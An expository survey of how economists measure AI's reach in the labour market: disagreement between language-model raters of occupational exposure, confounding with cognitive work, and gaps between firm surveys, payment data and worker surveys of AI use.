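Sources differ on what this study's best-known range, 0.14 to 0.51, describes. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), another exposure study, reports it as the range of mean exposure. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article from Yin's own university, Northwestern, describes it as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion article by Yin, calls it the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". The figures fit mean exposure, because 0.51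 is about 3.6 times 0.14, the ratio the paper gives for the mean. The share of high-risk occupations is a separate result and varies even more, from 3 to 51 percent according to the Northwestern article.

Yin and colleagues then used each model's scores in difference-in-differences estimates. For individual workers, the largest coefficient was 2.4 times the smallest. For counties, the estimate was negative and statistically significant with one model's scores, but positive and insignificant with another's. The choice of model can therefore determine whether a study finds a statistically significant effect. The IZA article overstates the county result by describing it as one model predicting employment losses and another predicting gains, since an insignificant positive estimate is compatible with no effect or even a small loss.

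Part of the 2.4-fold gap may come from differences in scale, because the same change in employment yields a larger coefficient when a model's scores are closer together. In *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, Ogut and Yin (2026) put scores from the same three models and the original GPT-4 ratings on a common scale before relating them to US employment. The four coefficients then ranged only from −0.197 to −0.262.

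It is also unclear how much the models' rankings of occupations differ. Ogut and Yin report correlations above 0.88 between every pair of the four models' occupation scores, but Northwestern quotes Yin as saying that the rankings "barely correlate". Northwestern gives the example of accountants, whom Claude 4.5 rated as highly exposed and Gemini 2.5 rated much lower. The quotation may refer to a narrower measure, such as direct exposure alone, where rankings from different scores agree less. For full occupation scores, the published correlations are better evidence than the quotation.

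### Nine models rate British jobs

In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) tested more models and varied more of the rating process. They took 44 work activities from a British survey, such as writing long documents or selling, and had nine models from three developers rate each activity in 25 groups of occupations. They adapted the Eloundou rubric by lowering the required time saving from a half to a quarter, and asked each model for the probability of each exposure class instead of a single label. Each worker's score then depended on how important that worker said each activity was.

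The rankings were fairly stable, with correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.74 to 0.92, but the score levels varied widely. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 was under 0.1 percent with one model and 38 percent with another. Henseke and colleagues therefore used only each worker's percentile rank in their later analysis.

They also measured which parts of the rating process mattered most. The table shows how reliably a single rating reproduces the ordering from another, with 1 meaning the orderings match perfectly.

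| What changed between ratings | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 |
| Random seed, GPT-4o | 0.891 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.845 |
| Model version, within OpenAI | 0.841 |
| Developer | 0.756 |
| Model version, within Google | 0.745 |

Rerunning the same model changes the scores little, so a researcher who does only that will overestimate how stable they are. Switching between versions of Google's models changed the ordering about as much as switching between developers.

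This makes it risky to update a score by giving an old rubric to a new model. Average exposure fell from 0.40 to 0.29 across three generations of Google's models, even though AI was improving. Anyone who compared the first and last scores would have concluded that AI could help with less work than before.

### Adding rater disagreement to the standard error

A study that uses one model's scores normally reports a standard error that reflects sampling, meaning which workers or vacancies happened to be in the data. It leaves out the possibility that another model would have given a different answer. Henseke and colleagues estimated each result nine times, once per model, and averaged the nine coefficients. They then calculated the uncertainty with a formula that the statistician Donald Rubin developed for surveys with missing answers:

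total variance = average squared standard error + (1 + 1/9) × variance of the nine coefficients

The first term is sampling uncertainty and the second is disagreement between models. The extra 1/9 accounts for there being only nine models. The new standard error is the square root of the total.

In their estimate for new job advertisements after 2022, which controls for remote work, each model's scores gave a standard error of about 0.009, so the formula's first term is about 0.0001. The nine coefficients ranged from −0.015 to +0.167, with a variance of 0.0042, so the second term is about 0.0047. The two terms add up to 0.0048. The square root of that is the combined standard error, 0.069, which is more than seven times the typical standard error from one model.

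The average coefficient across the nine models was 0.094, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero once the standard error includes disagreement between the models. Yet seven of the nine gave a significant positive coefficient on their own. A researcher who used GPT-5.5 would have reported that advertisements rose in exposed occupations, while one who used GPT-4o would have reported no change.

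The choice of model hardly changed the study's pay estimate. After 2022, hourly pay in more exposed occupations fell by about 2 percent relative to less exposed ones, and all nine models gave a significant fall of between 1.8 and 2.2 percent. Disagreement among the models made up about 5 percent of the total variance, which raises the standard error by only 2 or 3 percent. But the pay gap had been narrowing since before ChatGPT, so the models' agreement isn't evidence that AI caused the fall.

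Disagreement among the models accounted for most of the variance in the vacancy estimate, partly because the data had more than a million observations, which left little sampling error. Controlling for remote work also contributed, because remote work had a correlation of 0.82 with exposure across occupations, so the control removed most of the variation on which the models agreed. Before Henseke and colleagues added it, all nine models showed a significant fall in advertisements, although disagreement about its size already made up 92 percent of the variance.

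The method's creators acknowledge its limits. They chose the nine models deliberately rather than at random from all possible raters, so the usual interpretation of a 95 percent confidence interval doesn't apply. The formula also can't detect an error that all nine models share. If every model overrates the exposure of legal work because its training data included the same excited articles about AI and lawyers, the nine coefficients will be similar and the standard error will stay small.

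### AI exposure or cognitive work?

*Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) compared three scores with simple indices of how much cognitive and manual ability each of 773 occupations requires.

| Score | Correlation with cognitive index | Correlation with manual index |
|---|---|---|
| Felten | 0.85 | −0.91 |
| Eloundou (GPT-4 ratings) | 0.70 | −0.83 |
| Webb (patents) | 0.13 | not given |

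Rai found that a single factor accounts for about 88 percent of the variation across the AI applications in the Felten index, so listing them separately adds little information. Occupations with higher Felten and Eloundou scores had higher wages, but after Rai controlled for cognitive content, higher scores went with lower wages. The same control almost eliminated a divergence in wages between exposed and less exposed occupations that predated ChatGPT's release. Controlling for how routine the work was changed neither result much.

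Ogut and Yin reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They took 232 O\*NET measures of skills, abilities and working conditions, none of them about AI exposure, and extracted the single dimension that best summarised the differences between occupations. It runs from physical work, such as repairing and lifting, to reading and computer work. Its rank correlation was 0.91 with the Felten index and 0.87 with a score that combined the Felten index and the four language models' ratings. Across 333 occupations, the combined score's rank correlation with the share of workers who reported using AI was only 0.28. That correlation needn't be high, because exposure is different from use, but the combined score tracks how cognitive a job is far more closely than how many of its workers use AI.

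Webb's patent score had almost no correlation with either of the other two scores in Rai's data, and its wage results did not reverse. This doesn't make it a better measure of AI, since random numbers would also be unrelated to cognitive work. Rai notes that the validity of Webb's score remains untested, and Ogut and Yin treat it as measuring something different, closer to where inventors are developing substitutes for human work. Their employment coefficient for Webb's score was close to zero (+0.023), while the coefficients for all their other measures were negative.

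### Digital tools and reported AI use

Henseke and colleagues tested whether exposure scores are specific to AI. Workers in the British survey answered questions about four workplace technologies: automated machinery, software that simplifies complex mental tasks, information-sharing technology, and software with AI. The researchers compared workers in the same broad class of occupation whose exposure differed by one interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

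The more exposed worker was 22.6 percentage points more likely to report using AI software. The same worker was also 23.9 points more likely to use information-sharing technology, which need not involve AI, and 17.8 points more likely to use the decision software. Exposure didn't predict the use of automated machinery. The score therefore separates digital work from physical work, but on its own it predicts AI use no better than it predicts ordinary office technology use.

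Controlling for each worker's use of the other three technologies reduced the gap in AI use from 0.226 to 0.149, so about a third of the original relationship reflected general use of digital tools. The adjusted gap was between 0.128 and 0.161 for every model. In a separate test that controlled for nine existing exposure measures, including the Felten and Eloundou scores, the gap was still 0.154.

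This is reasonable evidence that the British index contains some information specific to AI. The figure of two thirds is less certain. Some of the decision software may itself use AI, and controlling for it would then remove part of what the index should predict. There could also be an error in the other direction, because workers in jobs that the press describes as exposed may be quicker to call their software "AI", and the models may have learned from the same press coverage.

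### How a valid score can fail to isolate AI

A valid exposure score should correlate with cognitive work, because language models process text and so should be more useful to a policy analyst than to a roofer. The overlap between cognitive work and the Felten and Eloundou scores therefore doesn't prove that the scores are wrong.

Using the score to explain a change in employment or pay is harder, because researchers can mistake the effect of other things that affect cognitive jobs at the same time for the effect of AI. Besides remote work, these could include higher interest rates or a change in demand for graduates.

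Rai recommends controlling for cognitive content, but doing so removes most of the variation in the Felten index. The two have a correlation of 0.85, so cognitive content accounts for 0.85² = 72 percent of the variation, leaving 28 percent. The control also increases the share of variation that is noise. If noise is 10 percent of the original variation and is unrelated to cognitive content, it becomes 10 / 28 = 36 percent of what remains, and the estimated effect of AI shrinks by 36 percent.

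The control may also remove a real effect. If AI reduced hiring equally in all cognitive jobs, a regression that controlled for cognitive content would find no effect of AI. So when an estimate disappears under this control, as in Rai's wage results, neither the original estimate nor the new one is good evidence of whether AI had an effect.

### Several raters, reported ranges and outside evidence

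Averaging ratings from several models is the simplest way to reduce disagreement. In the British data, a single rating had a reliability of 0.75, the average of three would have 0.90, and the average of all nine 0.96. Most of the gain comes from the first few models, provided they include different versions as well as different developers.

Ogut and Yin use disagreement between raters to correct the coefficient. They split the raters into two groups and average each group's scores. If the groups make unrelated errors, whatever the two averages have in common should be real exposure, so they can estimate how much noise has shrunk the coefficient. Using the four language models and the Felten index, they obtained an employment coefficient of −0.239. Differences in how the raters stretch the scale added only about 1 percent uncertainty. Sampling error was far larger, with a confidence interval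 from −0.419 to −0.064.

The correction assumes that the raters don't share errors. Ogut and Yin checked this by removing what the four models' ratings had in common, and found that what remained was almost uncorrelated. But this check can't detect an error shared by all four models, because that error would have been removed too. The correction also doesn't address other causes of the employment change. When Ogut and Yin left out the pandemic years, the coefficient became 0.042 and was statistically insignificant.

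Northwestern reports a more basic objection from Yin and colleagues, who say it is circular to use a technology to measure its own reach. This may matter less than it seems, because the British index correlates about as closely with the Eloundou scores from human raters (0.76) as with those from GPT-4 (0.75). Both sets of scores could still reflect the same mistaken beliefs about AI.

Yin also recommends reporting the range of estimates across models instead of one number. This takes little work and would have immediately exposed the vacancy problem. However, a range covers only the choices that the researchers varied. Henseke and colleagues found that raising the required time saving from a quarter to a half, with the same model, cut the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 from 29 to 4 percent. A range across nine models using the same threshold would not show that difference.

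A different rubric may also reduce disagreement between models. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* scores how feasible it would be to train AI on a task by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and feedback. It compared occupation scores from three models. The main model's scores had a correlation of about 0.97 with each of the others', and the three averages were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1. This is much closer agreement than the 3.6-fold gap in Yin and colleagues' study, so language models don't always disagree widely as raters. However, the comparison did not include older versions of the same models, and the version used made a large difference in the British study.

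Another proposal is to give the raters evidence. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, found that when a model saw no evidence, changing only its temperature, a setting for how random its output is, changed more than 20 percent of labels. When the model saw passages from news and research and information about the workplace, less than 1.6 percent of labels changed. Where the two sets of labels disagreed, human and AI judges preferred the ones with evidence in over 72 percent of cases.

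Both results should be read with caution. A model that reads the same passages each time may repeat the same mistake. In their later paper, Mouchel and colleagues say that the comparisons they ran while developing their index used selected items, and they no longer count those comparisons as evidence of which labels are right. In later tests, adding evidence and stricter instructions brought the spacing of occupation scores closer to recorded Claude use, but the scores distinguished physical tasks from other tasks slightly less well. Average scores still varied across the seven models, from 0.21 to 0.37.

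These remedies can make a score more stable, but they can't distinguish AI exposure from cognitive work, because even perfectly consistent raters would give cognitive jobs high scores. To do that, researchers need cases where exposure or use differs between people who do similar work. The résumé study by Hampole and colleagues assigned different exposure scores to loan officers at different banks, depending on what each bank's AI specialists were building. Surveys that record which firms and workers use AI also allow such comparisons.

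## Asking firms whether they use AI

Economists can also ask firms whether they use AI, but different surveys give very different results. In December 2025, about 18 percent of US firms said they used AI in the BTOS, a survey of businesses that the Census Bureau conducts every two weeks. A month earlier, the figure was 78 percent in the Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta conducts among senior executives.

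Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares these figures in a note for the Federal Reserve Board. The 18 percent figure is the share of firms that use AI, while the 78 percent figure is weighted by employment, so it is the share of workers employed at firms that use AI. The surveys also differ in how their questions are worded and who is asked. Allen cites Crane, Green and Soto, who examined 16 surveys and found that estimates of AI use at work already ranged from about 5 to 40 percent in mid-2024.

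### How a change of wording raised the rate

When the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used "in any of its business functions", the share of firms reporting AI use rose almost at once from about 10 to 17 percent. Real growth took more than ten months to add about as much, raising the share under the new wording from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the survey's results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

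The bureau's explanation of the change draws on interviews with respondents. Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, quotes the main findings in its post *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Some respondents thought the old question didn't apply to them because they didn't see their business as producing goods or services. Others first answered no, then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management, or through features built into other software.

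The rewording also changed how industries compare. Allen reports that the rate rose by 10.6 points (47 percent) in professional services and by 7.5 points (159 percent) in manufacturing. By these figures, professional services firms were almost five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old wording, but less than three times as likely under the new one. Manufacturers know that they produce goods, so many of those that use AI probably use it in the office and not on the production line. The rate also rises more clearly with firm size under the new wording, whereas under the old one it was similar for all groups of firms with fewer than 250 employees.

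A study that follows industries across November 2025 therefore can't correct for the change in the question by subtracting the average jump. The old series can still show growth within its own period, such as the rise of 3.9 points, or 68 percent, that Allen found for the year to September 2025. Ramp's post goes too far in saying that changing a question makes earlier data essentially worthless.

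The wording changed again less than a year later. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* The BTOS has used the new term since 19 October, with a note that super intelligence was formerly called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, points out that firms last saw the question 12 weeks earlier, under the old name.

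The effect seems small so far. The rate was 24.6 percent in the last survey before the change, then 24.2 percent, and then 25.0 percent in the two weeks to 1 November. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of firms answering "do not know" rose to 13.9 percent, and that nobody has established a link with the new name. A link would be hard to establish because the bureau changed the examples in the question at the same time. The old examples were technologies, such as machine learning and voice recognition. The new ones are mostly uses, such as customer service and pricing, and might remind some firms of AI they would otherwise have forgotten. A confusing name and more helpful examples could offset each other and leave the rate almost unchanged.

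### The comparison with Europe

Before the first rewording, American firms seemed well behind European ones. In early 2025 the BTOS rate was about 7 percent, while the European rate was around 20 percent. Yet surveys of workers showed more AI use in the United States. Bick, Blandin and colleagues tried to explain this discrepancy in the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

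The European survey, which the EU's statistical office Eurostat coordinates in 32 countries, asks about eight technologies, such as speech recognition and machine learning, rather than about AI in general. It asks whether the firm uses any of them for any purpose, and then what it uses them for. Among EU firms that use AI, 35 percent use it in marketing and sales and 31 percent in organising business processes, but only 21 percent in production. On average, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it in production.

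Bick and colleagues applied the relationship between those two shares across European countries to the American figure of 7 percent. They predicted that 34 percent of US firms would report using AI for any purpose, about the same as in the Netherlands. The rate later measured by the new BTOS question was 17 percent, half the prediction. Applying the same relationship to the October 2025 rate of 10 percent gives an even less accurate prediction, 45.4 percent.

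Excluding firms with fewer than ten employees from the BTOS, as the European survey does, makes little difference to the gap. Bick and colleagues think the European survey's list of technologies better explains it. A shop owner who answers no to a general question about AI may recognise "speech recognition" as something the shop's phone system does. Two supplements to the BTOS support this explanation, because they asked about more technologies or more business functions and found higher rates. But nobody has asked a sample of American firms about the technologies on the European list, so its effect on the US rate is unknown.

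The 7 percent used in the prediction may already have included some of the uses that the European multiplier was meant to add. The European survey lists production as one of several purposes, so a firm that uses AI only for marketing can say so. The old BTOS question asked only about production, so an advertising agency that used AI to write copy could reasonably have said that it used AI in producing a service. If enough firms answered this way, the prediction was too high.

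Bick and colleagues conclude that the apparent gap between firms' and workers' use of AI was "mostly illusory". The change in the survey question's wording doesn't justify that conclusion by itself, since it raised the rate by only about 7 points and left it at half the level they predicted. The case is stronger when the firm figures also account for where people work.

### From a share of firms to a share of workers

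Most American firms are tiny, but most employees work for large ones. Allen gives the share of firms and of employment in each size class. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives the rates of AI use in spring 2026 for the two largest classes. The other two rates in this table are assumptions, chosen to fit the bureau's statements about smaller firms and a national rate just under 20 percent.

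| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 19% (assumed) |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 25% (assumed) |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 32% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37% |

Weighting each rate by the share of firms gives the percentage of firms that use AI:

0.95 × 19 + 0.026 × 25 + 0.015 × 32 + 0.009 × 37 = 19.5.

Weighting by the share of employment gives the percentage of workers whose employer uses it:

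0.266 × 19 + 0.076 × 25 + 0.097 × 32 + 0.562 × 37 = 30.9.

The same answers therefore give a rate of about 20 percent or about 31 percent. Firms with at least 250 employees add only 0.3 points to the lower rate but almost 21 to the higher one. Changing the assumed rate for firms with 50 to 99 employees by 5 points moves the higher rate by only 0.4 points.

Willison charted rates for the survey's seven size classes, averaged over the six surveys to early October 2026. The rates ranged from 21.1 percent for firms with five to nine employees to 40.7 percent for those with 250 or more. Repeating the calculation with these rates, using a simple average for the four smallest classes, gives 23 percent of firms and 34 percent of employment without relying on assumed rates.

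*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI from November 2025 to January 2026, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. Weighting each size class's rate by employment could not produce 32 percent, because according to Willison's chart only about 30 percent of firms in the largest class used AI that winter. The likely explanation is that the rate for the "250 or more" class gives a firm with 300 employees the same weight as one with 300,000. The working paper found that in information, finance and professional services, 50 to 60 percent of very large firms used AI, or 60 to 70 percent when weighted by employment.

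The employment-weighted rate of 32 percent is the share of people who work at firms that use AI, not the share who use it themselves. If a supermarket chain has 20,000 employees and its ten-person marketing team uses an image generator, all 20,000 count as working at a firm that uses AI.

In the working paper's survey, 23 percent of firms also reported that their workers used AI in their tasks, and these firms accounted for 41 percent of employment. Since only 18 percent of firms reported using AI in a business function, at least 5 percent reported use by workers but not in a business function. In the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), a survey of individuals, 41 percent of workers also said they used generative AI for their jobs. But the firm survey's figure should be higher, because it counts everyone at a firm where anybody uses AI. Firms may therefore still be under-reporting their workers'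 use, or workers may be over-reporting it.

Firms that use AI differ in how much they use it. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of them used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in adapting their operations to it, were more likely to report cutting jobs because of it, though only 2 percent of firms reported any such cuts. After controlling for those two measures, Bonney and colleagues found no significant link between AI use in workers' tasks and job cuts. These are only correlations, but a study's conclusions about employment could depend on which of these measures of AI use it chose.

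### Why executives report more AI use

Weighting by employment raises the BTOS rate from 18 to 32 percent, which explains 14 points of the 60-point gap between the two surveys. Allen thinks differences in the samples and in what the surveys count probably matter most.

Firms with at least 250 employees make up 27 percent of the SBU's respondents but 2 percent of the BTOS's. This difference can't explain much more of the gap. If firms in each size class used AI at the rates in the table above, about 27 percent of firms in a sample with the SBU's mix of sizes would use it. The SBU's unweighted rate is 69 percent.

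The question itself probably explains more. The SBU asks about seven categories of technology, including robotics and autonomous vehicles. A warehouse whose only AI is a robot that stacks boxes could count as an AI user in the SBU, but none of the examples in the BTOS question would prompt it to say yes. Counting only text generation with large language models lowers the SBU's employment-weighted rate from 78 to 54 percent, so the broader list could account for up to 24 more points. That still leaves at least 22 points between the executives' use of language models and the BTOS rate for AI of any kind.

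Some of that difference may come from who answers. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 percent of firms actively used AI. According to Allen, they argue that executives are best placed to know what their firm uses. This is plausible for a company-wide contract, but less so for junior staff's use of chatbots. A chief executive may also count a trial that never went further.

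Executives may also feel pressure to claim that they use AI. Allen suggests that firms may have been reluctant to admit using chatbots when the technology was new and companies worried about security, but that senior leaders may now want to present AI as a way of improving efficiency. Allen cites a gap in expectations as possibly relevant evidence. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years, while employees predicted a rise of 0.5 percent.

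That gap shows that executives and employees have different expectations, but not that executives exaggerate current use. Nine in ten executives said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years, which is an unlikely answer from people trying to impress. More than two thirds said they used AI regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. A high adoption rate can therefore be accurate even when use is very light, which limits what can be inferred from it about productivity.

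### Who doesn't answer, and who doesn't know

The BTOS is much larger than the SBU, which received 1,032 responses to its AI questions. The BTOS sample contains about 1.2 million businesses, split into six groups that are each surveyed every 12 weeks for a year. It covers all types of employer outside farming, but not self-employed people without staff. Bonney and colleagues report that about 117,000 businesses responded while the second AI supplement was running, a response rate of around 10 percent.

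In a simple random sample of 117,000 firms, a rate of 18 percent would have a margin of error of only about 0.2 points. Non-response could cause a much larger error. If 14 percent of the 90 percent of firms that didn't respond used AI, the true rate would be 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 14 = 14.4 percent. If 22 percent of them did, it would be 21.6 percent. Adjusting for firm size and industry would help only if those explained why non-respondents differed. Firms whose owners are too busy to fill in a form might use AI less than other firms of the same size, or they might use it more because their owners are busy.

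Even so, non-respondents would have to use AI at a far higher rate than respondents to raise the overall rate from 18 percent to the levels executives report. For half of all firms in the sample to use AI, about 54 percent of non-respondents would have to use it, three times the rate among respondents.

In late 2025, between 10 and 11 percent of BTOS respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI. The published rate counts them in the total, so they lower it as much as firms that answered no. If their firms used AI as often as the others, the rate would be about 20 percent instead of 18. If all of their firms used it, the rate would be between 28 and 29 percent. Allen concludes that this lack of knowledge is meaningful but probably not the main reason the surveys differ, and these figures support that. The problem could be worse for the employment-weighted rate, since one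 person at a large company is less likely to know what every department does.

### Paying for AI

Spending records avoid the problems of wording and memory. Ramp publishes an index based on the payments it processes for its customers. It counts a business as an adopter in any month the business pays for an AI product or service, and it identifies these payments from the seller's name and the details on bills and receipts. In December 2025, Ramp's rate was 46.6 percent, while the BTOS rate was about 18 percent. By September 2026, Ramp's rate was 55.9 percent, up 12.1 points in a year, while the BTOS rate was about 24 percent.

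Ramp had criticised the old BTOS question for months, and the Census interviews showed that it was right about the wording. But the two measures were still almost 29 points apart in December 2025, after the question was made clearer. Ramp says that its figure probably understates adoption because it misses free tools and employees' personal accounts, and that it probably undercounts firms that get Google's Gemini through Google's office software at no extra charge. This is true of the firms in its data, but the figure isn't necessarily too low for American businesses in general.

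The index covers more than 85,000 firms, all of them Ramp customers. Companies that manage their spending through a financial technology firm may also be quicker to buy other new software. Differences in firm size can't explain the gap with the BTOS, because Ramp's rate for small businesses in September 2026 was 50.0 percent, higher than the BTOS rate of 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees.

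The two sources also differ on which industries use AI more than average. In early October 2026, 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses in the BTOS reported using AI, above the national rate of 24.6 percent. In Ramp's data for September, health care was well below average, at 42.5 percent against 55.9 percent overall. Manufacturing lagged in the BTOS supplement but was above average in Ramp's data, at 60.9 percent. Clinics may get much of their AI through medical records software, which Ramp wouldn't count as an AI purchase. The manufacturers in Ramp's data may also be unusual.

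Readers can also mistake Ramp's figures for a measure of all American businesses. FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, recently added 14 of Ramp's series. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) introduces them by stating that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026, but the data support this only for businesses that use Ramp. The post does warn that the series leave out free tools, AI built into other software and how intensively firms use what they buy. It also refers readers to notes on how well the index represents American business.

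Ramp also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells a product that helps firms manage their spending on AI models, so it benefits if more of them see AI as a large and growing cost. Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) calls surveys of AI adoption often unreliable and highlights the faster revenue growth of customers that spend heavily on AI. This interest is a reason to check Ramp's broader claims against sources that don't depend on its customers. It doesn't make the payment data wrong, and the index records actual payments, which surveys can't.

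Other companies with payment data define adoption differently. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* counts a firm as an adopter if it has ever paid for an AI service, and as a user only if it pays during the period being measured. If 20 out of 100 firms have paid for an AI service and 8 of them have since cancelled, the adoption rate is 20 percent but only 12 percent are users. For a fixed group of firms, the adoption rate can never fall, so it would stay at 20 percent even if every firm stopped paying.

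Payment data can measure how intensively firms use AI as well as whether they have adopted it, though most uses of Ramp's index rely on the adoption rate. Among Ramp customers that paid for AI in September 2026, the median firm spent $15.70 per employee per month. The median among the top 1 percent was $9,567.53, about 600 times as much.

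## Asking workers whether they use AI

A firm that reports using AI may have one user or thousands, so economists also survey workers. The most detailed American source is the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64 that began in 2020. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure how many people in each occupation use generative AI, and for which tasks. Researchers can use these results to test directly whether exposure scores predict use.

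### From a job title to AI-assisted tasks

The survey defines generative AI as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, and gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. It then asks workers, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?"

To find each worker's occupation, the survey asks for a job title and suggests matches from a list of more than 40,000. About 40 percent of workers pick one of these suggestions. The others choose from the five occupations that a matching program ranks as most likely, given their title and industry. About 4 percent of workers find no match, and the researchers drop them.

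The survey shows each worker only the ten most important tasks for their occupation, because a list of thousands would be too long to answer. These come from O\*NET's 2,040 "detailed work activities", which are shorter and plainer than its task statements. Workers tick the activities they do, 4.7 on average. Those who use generative AI at work then tick the activities they regularly use it for.

A task's adoption rate is the share of respondents doing that task, in any occupation, who regularly use AI for it. The rate for preparing research reports is 60.7 percent, the second highest of all tasks. No respondents reported using AI to drive trucks or collect specimens from patients.

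### Checks on the sample

Each round has about 5,000 respondents, and Bick and colleagues combined the four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026. The respondents belong to a commercial panel of about 15 million people who signed up online and receive a small payment for each survey. They are not a random sample, so the researchers set quotas for characteristics such as age, education and income, and weight the answers to match the Current Population Survey (CPS).

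The sample's mix of occupations had a correlation of 0.85 with the CPS even before weighting. This is more reassuring than the almost perfect match after weighting, which is to be expected because the weights include occupation. Industries, earnings and hours were also close to official figures, although the quotas didn't target them.

None of this rules out the most obvious problem, that people who take paid surveys online may be more willing to try a chatbot than others with the same job and education. The best evidence against this is that the rate of ChatGPT use in the RPS was close to that in a 2024 survey that recruited people at randomly chosen addresses and included some without internet access.

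The answers are also fairly stable. Adoption rates by occupation in November 2025 correlated at 0.80 to 0.84 with those in the other three rounds, and rates by task correlated at 0.73 to 0.76. Correlations this high rule out purely random answers, but not mistakes that people repeat in every round.

In May 2026, 45.2 percent of workers said they used generative AI for work, up from 40.7 percent the previous November (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*). But Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which publishes the RPS results, puts the rate for August 2026 at 40.5 percent.

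With about 3,700 workers in each round, a simple random sample would have a margin of error of about 2.3 points for the change between two rounds. Weighting widens that margin somewhat, but a fall of 4.7 points is still hard to attribute to chance. People may really have used AI less over the summer, or the panel may have included different kinds of people. Until there are more rounds, it is better to treat the 45 percent estimate as somewhere between 40 and 50 percent.

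### Do exposure scores predict use?

Bick and colleagues compared adoption rates with six exposure scores, using only occupations with at least 20 respondents and giving larger ones more weight.

| Exposure score | Correlation with reported use | Variation between occupations explained |
|---|---|---|
| Felten | 0.73 | 52.9% |
| Eloundou, full credit for added software (ζ) | 0.70 | 49.6% |
| Eloundou, half credit (β) | 0.63 | 40.2% |
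| Webb (patents) | 0.48 | 22.8% |
| Eloundou, no credit (α) | 0.21 | 4.5% |
| Brynjolfsson (machine learning) | 0.08 | 0.6% |

The three Eloundou versions differ only in δ, the credit for tasks that need extra software. It is 0 in the α version, one-half in β and 1 in ζ, which treats all the software as already built.

The ζ version probably predicts best because companies have since built much of that software. But the right value of δ is still uncertain, because the same scores matched recorded Claude use best when δ was one-half.

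The Brynjolfsson score probably did poorly because its raters were judging an earlier technology. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) scored occupations separately for successive stages of AI and compared the scores with the same survey. The correlation with reported use was −0.01 for exposure to machine learning from before generative AI, 0.40 for exposure to chatbots, and 0.57 for exposure to models that reason step by step. It was highest, at 0.77, for the increase in exposure from chatbots to reasoning models.

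Dominski and colleagues also tested two of the older scores and got 0.73 for the ζ version and 0.70 for Felten's language-model index, the reverse of their order in the table. A gap of 0.03 is too small to justify choosing one score over the other.

Survey noise explains little of why these correlations fall below 1. A correlation of about 0.82 between single rounds implies a reliability of about 0.95 for four rounds combined, which would reduce a true correlation of 0.75 to 0.73. Noise is a bigger problem for small occupations, which may partly explain why Ogut and Yin, who covered 333 occupations, found a much weaker link between exposure and reported use.

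### Ranking occupations and predicting workers

With a correlation of 0.73, the Felten index is a decent stand-in for adoption when ranking occupations, but it is much worse at predicting whether a particular worker uses AI. A worker's detailed occupation explains 17.6 percent of the variation in use between workers, which is the most any occupational score could explain. The Felten index explains 8.6 percent and the ζ version 8.1 percent, about half of that maximum.

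A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Two jobs employ the same number of people, 60 percent of workers use AI in one and 30 percent in the other, and a score predicts both rates exactly. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes. Across all workers, p is 0.45, so the variance is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The variance between the jobs is 0.15² = 0.0225. The score therefore explains 0.0225 / 0.2475, or 9 percent, of the variation between workers, even though its correlation across jobs is perfect. Someone who used the score to guess whether each worker uses AI would be wrong about 35 percent of workers.

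Over 80 percent of occupations have AI adoption rates above 20 percent, but *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a research summary from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, notes that at least half of workers use AI in only 40 percent of occupations. Even among computer programmers, about a fifth don't use it.

Scoring tasks instead of occupations doesn't help much. The ζ version correlates at 0.66 with tasks' adoption rates, but explains only 2.8 percent of the variation in whether a given worker uses AI for a given task. The worker's occupation explains slightly more of that variation (11.1 percent) than the task does (10.7 percent).

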